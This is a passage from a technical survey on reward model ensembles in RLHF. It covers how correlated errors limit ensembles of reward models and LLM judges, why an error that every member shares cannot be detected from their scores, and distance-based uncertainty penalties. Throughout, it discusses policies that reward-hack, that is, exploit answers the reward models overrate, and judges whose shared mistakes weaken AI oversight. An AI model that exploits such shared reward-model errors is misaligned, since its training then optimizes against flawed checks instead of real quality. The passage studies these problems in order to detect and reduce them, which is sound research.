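Smaller datasets also make each member less accurate. Suppose a reward model trained on all the data has error variance v because the dataset is finite, and this variance is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons. Five members trained on separate fifths of the data then each have variance 5v, and their average has variance 5v/5 = v, the same as a single model trained on everything.

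In this simple case, splitting the data into fifths does not make the ensemble more accurate, but it makes the error show up as disagreement among the five models. If all five were trained on all the data, they would share the error and not disagree because of it. In practice, splitting may make the ensemble somewhat less accurate, because a network trained on too little data can also miss patterns in a way that averaging does not repair. The scaling law of Aouad and colleagues, in which the best attainable gain grows as √(log M) for M comparisons, gives a rough idea of how much each member loses. Cutting 50,000 comparisons to 25,000 would lower the gain by about 3%, and cutting them to 10,000 would lower it by about 8%.

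### Ten scoring layers on one base

The same-base ensemble that takes the least compute is one network with several scoring layers that take the same hidden state as input. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, put ten such layers on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. They first trained the whole network with one scoring layer on about 50,000 comparisons, then froze it and trained all ten layers. On a scale from 1 to 20, the ten scores for the same answer had an average variance of 4.2 to 5.6. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), by the same researchers, appears to describe the same ensemble, so it does not add independent evidence.

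This looks like a lot of disagreement for models that share everything but their last layer. Much of it, however, may come from the constant that comparisons leave open. For one comparison, the gradient of the loss with respect to the scoring weights w is

−(1 − p)·(h⁺ − h⁻),

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden states for the better and worse answers and p is the predicted probability that the better one wins. Anything the two hidden states have in common cancels out. Training therefore has little effect on how a scoring layer responds to the common part, and each layer's response stays close to its random starting value.

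Using the variance of the difference between two answers' scores on the same prompt avoids this problem. Suppose each score has a part common to both answers and a part specific to each, and the specific parts are independent with equal variance. The variance of the difference is then twice that of the specific part. The last column below applies this to answer pairs from RewardBench to estimate how much of the raw variance could affect a comparison.

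| Category | Variance of scores | Variance of score differences | Share of variance specific to an answer (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 28% |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 | 8% |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 14% |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 1% |

On this estimate, 72 to 99% of the apparent disagreement does not affect which answer the ensemble prefers. Some real disagreement remains on chat, where the standard deviation of the score difference is about 1.5 points. On reasoning it is only 0.3, so the ten scoring layers behave almost like one reward model, although their raw scores vary about as much as in the other categories.

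A rule that penalizes raw variance could thus mostly penalize differences that do not matter. Banerjee and colleagues also trained policies against 20 scoring layers on one 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using AlpacaFarm's human-preference reward model as the reference evaluator. They estimated the probability that a policy ended up worse than it started, under five limits on how far it could move. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, this probability was 28 to 64% when training used the average score alone. Subtracting 0.1 times the variance, as Coste and colleagues had done, barely changed it (27 to 62%). If the variance is nearly the same for every answer to a prompt, subtracting it hardly changes the ranking of the answers.

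Centring the scores for each prompt and dividing them by their variance worked much better, with a probability of 5 to 7%. Dividing by the variance also gives less weight to prompts whose scores vary widely, so it can change training even when it leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. The improvement was smaller for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy, from 16–38% to 15–25%.

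## Whether models from different families err independently

Reward models fine-tuned from one checkpoint share many errors. Combining models from different developers, with different architectures and training data, reduces this overlap, but their errors remain far from independent. Most of the evidence comes from language models prompted to answer questions or judge answers, and it may not fully apply to reward models.

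### How often two models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, HuggingFace's (349 models, 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions). For the third, 20 models rated how well the résumé fitted the job description in 1,800 résumé-job pairs, and the team rated 450 of these pairs by hand.

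On the leaderboards, they measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. On HuggingFace, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On Helm, where questions have four options, the average was 60%, compared with 33.3% for random choice. For the résumés, they measured how strongly the models' deviations from the human ratings were correlated across models.

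A regression on the characteristics of each pair gave the following estimates. The last row adds up the separate and joint effects of accuracy.

| | HuggingFace | Helm | Résumés (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different companies, average accuracy | 39.8% | 60.2% | 0.65 |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | No data | No data |
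| Both models one standard deviation more accurate (calculated) | +5.0 points | +13.5 points | +0.09 |

The most accurate models are the most likely to be wrong together, which is a problem for anyone building an ensemble, because those are the models one would most like to include. On Helm, accuracy had a much larger effect than sharing a developer. Models of similar size also made more similar errors.

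Sharing a base seems to matter more than sharing a developer. Two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently built on the other's language model, gave the same answer on 97% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 matched on 99.9% of such questions, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Models from different companies may therefore still share a base.

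These rates don't measure how often two models are both wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes joint failure from error agreement. Joint failure is the probability that both models are wrong if at least one is, and error agreement is the probability that they give the same wrong answer if both are wrong. When reward models choose between two answers, there is only one wrong choice, so error agreement is always 100% and only joint failure can vary.

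In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), on average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not reliably select the correct answer.

### Nine models worth about two votes

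In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli measured joint failure in a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets, where each item had labels from 100 people, and treated the most common label as correct.

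For each model, Kohli recorded a 1 where it was wrong and a 0 where it was right, then correlated these records for all 36 pairs. On MNLI, the main dataset, the mean correlation was 0.391. By the formula for the effective number of members, the panel was worth

9/(1 + 8 · 0.391) = 9/4.128 = 2.18 independent votes.

At this correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth only 2.6.

The formula uses the mean correlation, which could hide a few clusters of near-identical models. Kohli also calculated the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which measures how much of the models' errors follows a single common pattern. It is 1 if the errors are uncorrelated and 9 if they are identical. Here it was 4.17, and 9/4.17 gives 2.16 votes, almost the same as before. The two methods agree exactly when all correlations are equal, so the close match suggests that the shared error was spread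 fairly evenly across the panel.

All nine models were wrong on 51 items and all nine were right on 290. If their errors were independent, with the same average error rate of 32.5%, we would expect all nine to be wrong on about 0.04 items and right on about 29.

To measure how much this reduced accuracy, Kohli simulated a panel of independent voters. The simulation divided the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, and estimated how often each model gave each answer for each correct label within each group. It then drew the nine votes for every item separately from these probabilities, took the majority, and repeated this 10,000 times. The simulated models were as accurate as the real ones in each group, but their votes within a group were independent. Their majority was right about 94% of the time on MNLI, 22 percentage points more than the real panel's.

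| Task | Mean correlation | Effective votes | Panel | Best single model | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

SNLI is the same task with different sentences, and AlphaNLI involves choosing which of two hypotheses better explains a situation. RewardBench, where the models chose between two answers to a prompt, is closest to what reward models do, and it had the highest correlation.

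More complex ways of combining the votes hardly helped. Weighting models by their accuracy raised accuracy on MNLI by 0.2 points. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each model's error rates from the votes alone, lowered it by 1.3 points but raised accuracy on AlphaNLI by 0.8, about a tenth of the shortfall. Weights based on the correlations raised accuracy on RewardBench to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI to 86.2%. Wang and colleagues had similar trouble with covariance-based weights. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the mean correlation on MNLI to 0.456.

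A majority vote ignores how confident each model is, so an average of scores might do better than these panels.

### A measure that corrects for accuracy and chance

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. If each is independently right 90% of the time, they are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called CAPA that subtracts this expected agreement:

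κ = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each sampled from its own probabilities. On one question this is Σ p₁(o)·p₂(o), summed over the options o, and CAPA averages it over all questions. Expected agreement treats the models as independent. If they give the correct option average probabilities a₁ and a₂, and every question has k options, it is

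a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1).

A value of zero means that the models agree as often as independent models of their accuracy would.

An ordinary correlation between errors already adjusts for the models' accuracy. CAPA also distinguishes between different wrong answers and uses the probabilities the models assign to each option. Suppose two models are certain of every answer, score 70% on four-option questions and miss exactly the same ones. Their errors have a correlation of 1 whichever wrong options they choose. CAPA is also 1 if they always choose the same wrong option, but only (0.70 − 0.52)/0.48 = 0.375 if they always choose different ones.

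CAPA's ability to distinguish between different wrong answers doesn't help with preference pairs, which have only one wrong choice. Its use of the models' probabilities can also mislead. If two identical, well-calibrated models give one answer a 70% chance in every comparison, their CAPA is only 0.14, because two samples from the same uncertain prediction often differ. A low value can therefore reflect uncertainty as well as differences between the models.

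Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models in five groups of similar accuracy, comparing only models from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This trend also appeared when they used only the models' final choices, so greater confidence alone does not explain it. The result matches Kim and colleagues' finding, but it is not fully independent evidence because both teams used results from the same HuggingFace leaderboard.

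The paper also compares a Falcon3 model built on Mamba, an architecture that keeps a running summary of the text, with models built on the usual transformer. The models from outside the Falcon3 family are Llama and Mistral transformers of similar size and accuracy.

| Pair | CAPA, base models | CAPA, instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.062 | 0.111 |
| Falcon transformer and outside transformer | 0.024–0.042 | 0.158–0.173 |
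| Falcon Mamba and outside transformer | 0.011–0.017 | 0.058–0.067 |

Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning, but the table suggests a larger role for architecture. Replacing the Falcon transformer with the Mamba version more than halved the similarity to the outside model in all four comparisons. With only one Mamba family, however, the difference could come from something else in how its developer trained it. Instruction tuning greatly increased similarity, possibly because developers use similar instruction data.

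### Why pairwise correlations are not enough

Correlations between pairs do not determine how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives an example with three models. Each is wrong on half of the questions, and any two are both wrong on a quarter, so every pairwise correlation is zero. This is compatible with two very different situations:

- Exactly two models fail on three quarters of the questions, and none fails on the rest.
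- All three fail on a quarter of the questions, and exactly one fails on the rest.

The formula gives an effective number of three in both cases. In the first, the models never all fail together, but a majority vote is wrong 75% of the time. In the second, they all fail together 25% of the time, and a majority vote is wrong 25% of the time. For a reward model ensemble, the pairwise correlations determine the variance of the mean score, while the minimum score is too high only if every model overrates the answer.

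Chen then tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on mathematics problems with open-ended answers. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. Chen also fitted a statistical model in which each language model has a normally distributed hidden score on every problem and fails when that score is too low. Chen set the correlations between scores to match how often each pair of models failed together, as closely as a valid correlation matrix allowed. The fitted model predicted that all 67 would fail together on only 2.3% of problems.

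A simpler version with one common correlation fitted pairs of models well but underestimated how often the full group failed together by a factor of about 2.5. Chen attributes this to problems that every model gets wrong, which pairwise figures cannot distinguish from many smaller overlaps. The discrepancy should be much smaller for an ensemble of five on ordinary answers. Answers that every member overrates are rare, but optimization can make them common.

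An error in the answer key would also make all the models appear wrong. Chen guarded against this in a test on programming problems by keeping only problems for which a known solution passed the grader. All 18 models still failed on 5 of 63. Question format mattered too. On multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was always right. When Chen removed the options, every model failed on 10 of 79, although this version used fewer models, which makes joint failure more likely. Lucky guesses probably hide some shared errors in multiple-choice tests, and should hide even more when there are only two answers to choose from.

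### How much a different family adds

Three of these studies allow a comparison of models from the same family with models from different families. The last two columns give 1/ρ, the maximum number of independent models that an ensemble of any size could be equivalent to if every pair of its members had the average correlation, ρ.

| Study and task | Same family | Different families | Limit, same family | Limit, different families |
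|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | 0.44 | 0.39 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, mass-mean classifier | 0.36 | 0.26 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, logistic classifier | 0.42 | 0.35 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

The figure for MNLI is based on only two same-family pairs, one from OpenAI and one from Meta. The three most correlated pairs in that panel all paired models from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the panel's effective votes from 2.18 to 1.93.

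The last two rows come from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, who studied 15 open models from five families. They asked how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept one with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)).

Joint acceptance is the sum of a correlation term and an independent term, which would remain even if the models' errors were independent. For the mass-mean classifier, using different families reduced joint acceptance only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Among families with more than one model, the correlation term fell from 4.9% to 3.8%, while the independent term rose from 4.9% to 5.1%. With the logistic classifier, joint acceptance in this group stayed at 8.4%. When Gorbett and colleagues compared only models of similar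 size, even the difference in correlation was no longer significant.

Lowering the correlation between members' errors reduces the error variance of their average more in a larger ensemble than in a pair. Lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces that variance by 7% with two members and by 16% with five.

Models from the "same family" in this table may not share a base, because one developer's models often come from separate pretraining runs. The comparison therefore understates the difference between a same-base and a multi-base ensemble. Chen's *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found that repeated samples from one model had almost identical errors, while errors from different models were still substantially correlated, both within and across families. On MMLU-Pro, Chen measured a correlation of 0.80 between repeated samples from the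 best model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. Three different models beat three samples from the best one by 2.7 points on average.

Similar accuracy among the models was important to that gain. Across all 455 possible groups of three from a pool of 15 models, the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member on the harder questions. Adding a weak model from a new family can therefore make the vote less accurate overall, despite the added diversity.

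### Difficult items and faulty labels

Items that are hard or ambiguous for everyone would correlate errors even between models with no training in common. In Kohli's study, 36 of the 51 items that all nine models got wrong were in the third of items on which human annotators disagreed most. On 22 of the 51, no label had the support of half the annotators.

Ambiguity explains only a small part of the correlation. Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, which kept the effect of ambiguity and removed other overlap. This reduced the mean correlation from 0.391 to 0.060. Shared difficulty accounted for 6.8% of the 22-point shortfall when the items were split into three groups and 13.5% when they were split into ten. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.67 independent votes.

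For a human comparison, Kohli drew ten labels at random from each item's 100 human labels, and these were worth 5.8 votes. The same formula gives a correlation of about 0.08, all of which comes from differences between items, because the draws were otherwise independent.

Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of how hard an item is for a model, because some items may mislead every network trained on web text but give people no trouble. An ensemble of these networks would get such items wrong, whether the mistake is attributed to difficulty or to shared error.

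Faulty labels are a more serious problem for measurement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro and found seven questions on which at least 36 gave the same wrong answer. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Faulty labels do not explain the wider pattern, because every pair of models shared wrong answers more often than expected by chance, and Bradley considers most of the labels correct.

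Random label noise can make independent errors look correlated. Suppose two reward models each choose the worse answer independently in 20% of comparisons, and 25% of the human labels are wrong. Each model then disagrees with the label 35% of the time, and both disagree with it 19% of the time. Their measured errors have a correlation of (0.19 − 0.35²)/(0.35 · 0.65) = 0.30. Single human preference labels are therefore a poor basis for measuring ρ. Kohli's use of 100 labels per item avoids most of this problem.

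*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But if an event has a 70% chance of happening and all three models correctly forecast that probability, their errors are identical whatever happens. Part of the correlation must therefore come from outcomes that no one could have predicted.

### From prompted judges to reward models

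Fine-tuning on preferences could remove some errors that prompted models share and introduce others from the labels. Prompted judges also share a prompt. On RewardBench, all nine of Kohli's models tended to favour whichever answer came first, a mistake that a reward model scoring each answer separately cannot make. The correlation of 0.44 may therefore overstate how correlated reward models' errors are, at least in this respect.

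The classifiers of Gorbett and colleagues are more similar to reward models. Each was a linear function of a language model's final hidden state, fitted to labelled examples, much like a scoring layer on a frozen base. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the models' own yes-or-no answers (0.28 against 0.25 for the mass-mean classifier). Fitting the two classifiers in a pair to separate halves of the data lowered the correlation by only 0.04 for the logistic type and not at all for the mass-mean type, so most of the shared error did not come from shared training examples. However, the labels concerned facts, and preference labels may contain stronger common biases.

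*BaseReward* (2025) combined trained reward models built on bases from different families, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, both of which process images and text. Adding a third reward model, based on the text-only Qwen3, raised average accuracy on text from 80.7% to 82.7%. The paper attributes the gain to diversity, but the third model had trained only on text, so it may have been better at the task. The comparison measured accuracy on fixed test pairs, not correlated errors or what happens when a policy optimizes against the ensemble. When Rentschler and Roberts did optimize against prompted evaluators from four families, accuracy still collapsed late in training.

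A direct test would fine-tune one base with several seeds, and several equally capable bases from different families with one seed each, all on the same preference data. It would then use reliable labels to measure how correlated the errors are within each ensemble, and train policies against both ensembles. The bases must be equally capable because otherwise a gain from the mixed-family ensemble could come from a stronger member rather than from diversity.

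## Detecting an error that every member makes

Measuring how strongly reward models' errors are correlated requires knowing each answer's true quality, which the reward models cannot supply. Afrin and Shihab explain why adding members does not help and what an outside evaluator can contribute. Their theory is more convincing than their experiments, which are small and test the proposed method only on simulated data.

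### Which part of the error disagreement measures

Suppose that all members score answers on a common scale, and let q be an answer's true quality. Member i gives it the score sᵢ = q + eᵢ. If ē is the members' average error on this answer, each error has two parts:

eᵢ = ē + (eᵢ − ē).

Every member has the same first part, which raises or lowers the ensemble's mean score by ē. The second parts add up to zero across the members, so they leave the mean unchanged and appear only as disagreement. The squares also add up separately:

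Σ eᵢ² = m·ē² + Σ (eᵢ − ē)².

The errors of the m members form a vector with one coordinate per member. Its component along (1, …, 1) changes the mean score, and the perpendicular component produces disagreement among the members. Selecting the answer with the highest mean score can exploit only the first component.

The members' mean error is their shared error plus the average of their individual errors. If four members have a shared error with variance 1 and individual errors with variance 0.1, their expected disagreement is only 0.075, but their mean error has a variance of 1.025. Swapping the two variances raises the expected disagreement tenfold, to 0.75, but lowers the variance of the mean error to 0.35.

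### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

The proof takes one step. Let h assign a number to every answer, with an average of zero over the candidate answers to a prompt. Now imagine that each answer's true quality is q + h instead of q, and that every member's error is eᵢ − h instead of eᵢ. The scores are then

(q + h) + (eᵢ − h) = q + eᵢ = sᵢ,

exactly as before. The average error has changed from ē to ē − h, but nothing that one could calculate from the scores has changed. No such calculation can therefore tell the two situations apart. (The condition that h averages zero only rules out adding the same constant to every answer, which would not affect the choice between them.)

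For example, suppose that three members score an answer 7, 8 and 9. At least two explanations fit:

| True quality | Members' errors | Average error | Variance of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −1, 0, +1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 4 | +3, +4, +5 | +4 | 0.67 |

In the first case the ensemble is exactly right, and in the second it overrates the answer by 4 points. Here h is −4 for this answer and positive for some of the others. Adding a hundred more members with scores around 8 would not help distinguish the two cases.

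Extra assumptions can make it possible to detect an error that every reward model in an ensemble makes. For example, a method called CARE treats true quality and the causes of shared errors as separate hidden variables. It can recover quality without any labels if its assumptions about how these variables produce the scores are correct, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm those assumptions.

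### How a noisy evaluator creates a shared error

Without such assumptions, researchers need a reference evaluator, and this brings errors of its own. Suppose it reports q + η, where η is its error. A researcher who treats this report as the truth calculates member i's error as

sᵢ − (q + η) = eᵢ − η.

The evaluator's noise, η, contributes the same term, −η, to every member's measured error. If η is independent of the members' errors and has variance τ², it adds τ² to the variance of each measured error and to the covariance of every pair. Because η does not affect disagreement between members, it is indistinguishable in the data from an error that all members share.

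Evaluator error can greatly reduce the apparent number of effective members. An ensemble of five members with independent errors of variance 1 has five effective members. If the evaluator's error also has variance 1, the measured errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the ensemble appears to have only 1.67 effective members.

An evaluator that makes the same mistakes as the members has the opposite effect and makes their errors look less correlated than they are. If the evaluator's error η equals the shared error c, subtracting the evaluator's score removes c, and the members seem to have no shared error. T5-XXL was trained on the same preference labels as the reward models it evaluated, so it may have hidden some of their errors in this way. With a single imperfect evaluator, a researcher doesn't know whether the measured correlation is too high or too low.

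### Two evaluators with independent errors

Afrin and Shihab remove the artifact by using two evaluators, with errors η₁ and η₂. They measure one member's error with the first evaluator and the other member's error with the second. If all errors average zero, the covariance between the two measurements is

E[(eᵢ − η₁)(eₖ − η₂)] = E[eᵢeₖ] − E[eᵢη₂] − E[η₁eₖ] + E[η₁η₂].

If the evaluators' errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors, the last three terms are zero and only the true covariance remains. With a single evaluator, the last term would be E[η²] = τ², which is the source of the artifact.

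In a simulation with four members and an error correlation of 0.5, the true variance of the mean error was 0.625. When the evaluators' own errors had variance 1, the estimate of that variance was 1.626 with one evaluator and 0.623 with two.

The method assumes that the two evaluators make independent errors, which is unlikely if they are related language models. If they share some mistakes, E[η₁η₂] is positive and part of the artifact returns. If they also share some with the ensemble's members, the two middle terms hide part of the real shared error. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend evaluators that work in different ways, such as an exact check and a learned judge. An exact check might reject a correct solution because of its format, but this has little to do with why a language model finds an answer convincing.

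If the check is perfect, a second evaluator is unnecessary, and one that shares the members' mistakes would make the estimate worse. Using both is therefore most useful when the check is good but not perfect. A perfect check is rarely available for the qualities that reward models are meant to judge.

### What the audits found

The first audit covered five reward models from three families: three versions of OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model, one model based on Gemma 2B and one based on Mistral 7B. Two small language models wrote up to 32 answers to each of 200 test prompts, and a separate reward model based on Llama 3 8B served as the reference evaluator. The largest ensemble combined four models, leaving out one DeBERTa version. By this measure, it had 1.56 effective members on one language model's answers and 1.49 on the other's.

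The ensemble overstated the quality of its selected answers 33% less than a single DeBERTa model did in one case and 46% less in the other. The gap in quality between the selected answer and the best candidate shrank by only 10% and 16%, respectively. An ensemble can therefore give more realistic scores without choosing much better answers.

The figure of 1.5 effective members depends on a single learned evaluator, so it may reflect the artifact. If independent evaluator noise made up 30% of the measured error variance, the true figure would be about 1.9. If the evaluator shared the members' errors, the true figure could be below 1.5.

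The second audit avoided this problem by using GSM8K mathematics problems, where a good solution is one that matches the known answer. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 combinations of the five reward models. On 120 test problems, selecting by the mean of all five gave a correct solution 10% of the time, 2.8 percentage points more than the average for single reward models (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8 points).

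No other rule was reliably better than the mean. The mean selected 12 correct solutions, while the minimum, the uncertainty penalty and covariance-based weights each selected 13. CARE selected 11, and the member that had looked best on separate data selected 9. At least one correct solution was available for 44 of the 120 problems, so every rule failed on most of those 44. Only 3% of the language model's solutions were correct, which makes small differences between rules hard to detect.

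A third audit compared two possible evaluators, reward models based on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. If both scores were true quality plus independent errors, their covariance would equal the variance of true quality, which cannot be negative. Unless the negative correlation is due to chance, at least one evaluator violates the method's assumptions on open-ended prompts. A positive correlation would not have confirmed the assumptions, because shared errors can also produce one.

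An exact check did not help on programming problems because none of the language model's programs passed the tests, so every candidate received the same score. The two-evaluator correction has therefore removed the artifact only in simulated data.

### A guarantee that needs too much data

Afrin and Shihab also use the method to derive a guarantee on how far the ensemble can overrate its selected answer. They take two answers to the same prompt, so that any constant specific to the prompt cancels, and measure the difference in the ensemble's error with each evaluator. Half the average product of the two measurements estimates the error variance. To allow for chance, they add a margin, which for N pairs of answers is

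4·√(ln 40/(2N)).

With 80 pairs from GSM8K, the margin was 0.61, while the median estimate of the variance was only 0.017. In all 855 combinations of reward models, rules and numbers of candidates, the guaranteed upper bound on the error was no lower than the largest value the scale allowed. Reducing the margin to the median estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

Even 100,000 pairs would not make this guarantee useful for 32 candidates, because the bound also contains a term, independent of N, for rare, large errors. Under the paper's settings this term is (2/3)·ln(32/0.025) = 4.8, while the largest error the scale allows is 2. A tighter formula in the paper's appendix still gives about 2.9 at the median variance. A useful guarantee would therefore also need stronger assumptions about rare errors, which selection tends to find.

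All of these audits used reward models with at most 8 billion parameters and answers from language models with at most 1.5 billion. The audits support the claim that shared errors limit ensembles, but the figures may be quite different for larger models.

### Distance from the preference data

The proof rules out only methods that rely on the scores alone. A reward model's hidden state contains more information about an answer than the score does, and it can show how closely the answer resembles those in the preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues recommended uncertainty estimates based on this resemblance.

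Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, propose a measure that needs only one reward model. If h is the final hidden state for an answer, the uncertainty is proportional to

U = √(hᵀM⁻¹h), where M = λI + Σ hⱼhⱼᵀ.

The sum runs over every answer in the preference data, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. U is small if many training answers have hidden states in the same direction as h, and large if few do.

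The earlier reward model with two weights shows what this can detect. In its training data, length and substance were always equal, and every member with the same base scored a long, empty answer at about 2.7 instead of 0. Suppose there are 100 training answers, each with length 2 and substance 2, and λ = 1.

| Answer (length, substance) | True quality | Score | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (2, 2) | 2 | 2.0 | 0.10 |
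| Long and empty (3, 0) | 0 | 2.7 | 2.12 |
| Short and substantial (1, 3) | 3 | 1.2 | 1.42 |

U correctly marks the long, empty answer as unreliable, although the members hardly disagree about it. It also marks the short, substantial answer, which the model underrates. Distance indicates that a score may be wrong but not whether it is too high or too low, so subtracting a penalty lowers the short answer's score, which is already too low.

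The measure also misses errors learned from the preference data. If annotators consistently preferred long answers, long answers would be common in the data and U would be small for them. Distance is therefore better suited to detecting errors inherited from the base, though it can miss those too if the base represents a bad answer and a good one in nearly the same way.

Zhang and colleagues tested U with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the reward and a 13-billion-parameter one as the reference evaluator. During reinforcement learning, U rose as the gap between the two models' scores widened. U tracked this gap more closely than disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did, especially on Reddit summaries. But both U and the gap tend to grow as training continues, so this result is weaker evidence that U can identify which answers are overrated at a given point in training.

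In a separate experiment with human preference data, subtracting a penalty for U led to better policies than penalizing the ensemble's disagreement. GPT-4 and human judges preferred the summaries produced with the U penalty in 64% of comparisons and those produced with the ensemble penalty in 26%. For dialogues, the figures were 39.5% and 31%. The ensemble's members were less than half the size of the single model, which may explain part of the difference.

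### Distance from typical answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalize answers by their distance from the policy's usual answers instead of from the preference data. They train a small network to predict a reward model's hidden state for ordinary answers. The network's predictions are less accurate on unusual answers, so its squared prediction error serves as a penalty on the score.

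The predictor was trained on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to GSM8K training problems, then used with an OpenAssistant reward model in best-of-n selection. The table gives the accuracy of the selected answers at n = 512.

| Task | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

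On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone reached 79.3% and then fell as the number of candidates grew, and the penalty prevented most of that fall. But choosing the most typical answer while ignoring the reward worked nearly as well on GSM8K and better on the other two tasks. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from typical answers often being correct, and less from locating the reward model's mistakes. The penalty also favours answers in the expected format. A habit that the policy already has would look typical, even if the reward model overrates it.

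Unusual hidden states do not always indicate a reward hack. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared policies' answers before and after reinforcement learning. Answers with outlying hidden states were reliably reward hacks in a reward model that the team had trained to discard information irrelevant to preferences, but not in a standard reward model. However, GPT-4 identified the hacks by looking for known signs such as repetition and excessive caution, so the test may have missed subtler errors.

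It is also unclear whether distance measures uncertainty better than disagreement does. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared several kinds of ensemble with a single scoring layer whose uncertainty follows a formula much like the one for U. The single layer did best in most settings but not on every dataset. The comparison used fixed test pairs and did not optimize a policy.

### Using distance to decide when to ask

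Distance from the training data can also determine which answers go to an outside evaluator, to avoid penalizing good answers for being unusual. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a model to compare two answers and estimate how far each pair was from its training data. When the distance exceeded a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, made the comparison instead.

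Accuracy on RM-Bench, which is designed to separate content from style, was 68.0% without the judge and 88.1% when the judge made every comparison. It was 81.9% when the judge received the most distant 44% of pairs, and 77.1% when it received the same number at random. The benefit was smaller when the comparisons were used to train a policy. The policy's win rate on a set of difficult prompts was 28.1% without the judge. When the judge received about 18% of pairs, the win rate was 29.8% with pairs selected by distance and 28.5% with pairs selected at random.

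Like the penalty, distance-based selection would mostly miss a bias that the reward models learned from consistent patterns in the preference data, because it rarely sends familiar-looking answers to the judge. Also sending some randomly chosen pairs would give the judge a chance to find such errors, provided that it does not make them too.

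## Training ensemble members to disagree usefully

An ensemble can flag an overrated answer only if at least one member gives it a lower score. Members with a common base often overrate the same answers, so several research groups have changed the training to make members differ. Disagreement is useful when the members fit the preference data equally well but differ on answers whose scores the data don't determine, particularly answers the policy may later produce. More disagreement does not always make the ensemble better.

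In the earlier example of length and substance, reward models with weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) disagree usefully because they both fit the training answers perfectly but score a long, empty answer very differently. A third member with weights (0.5, 0.2) would also disagree, but mainly because it underrates every ordinary answer.

### Pushing the members' weights apart
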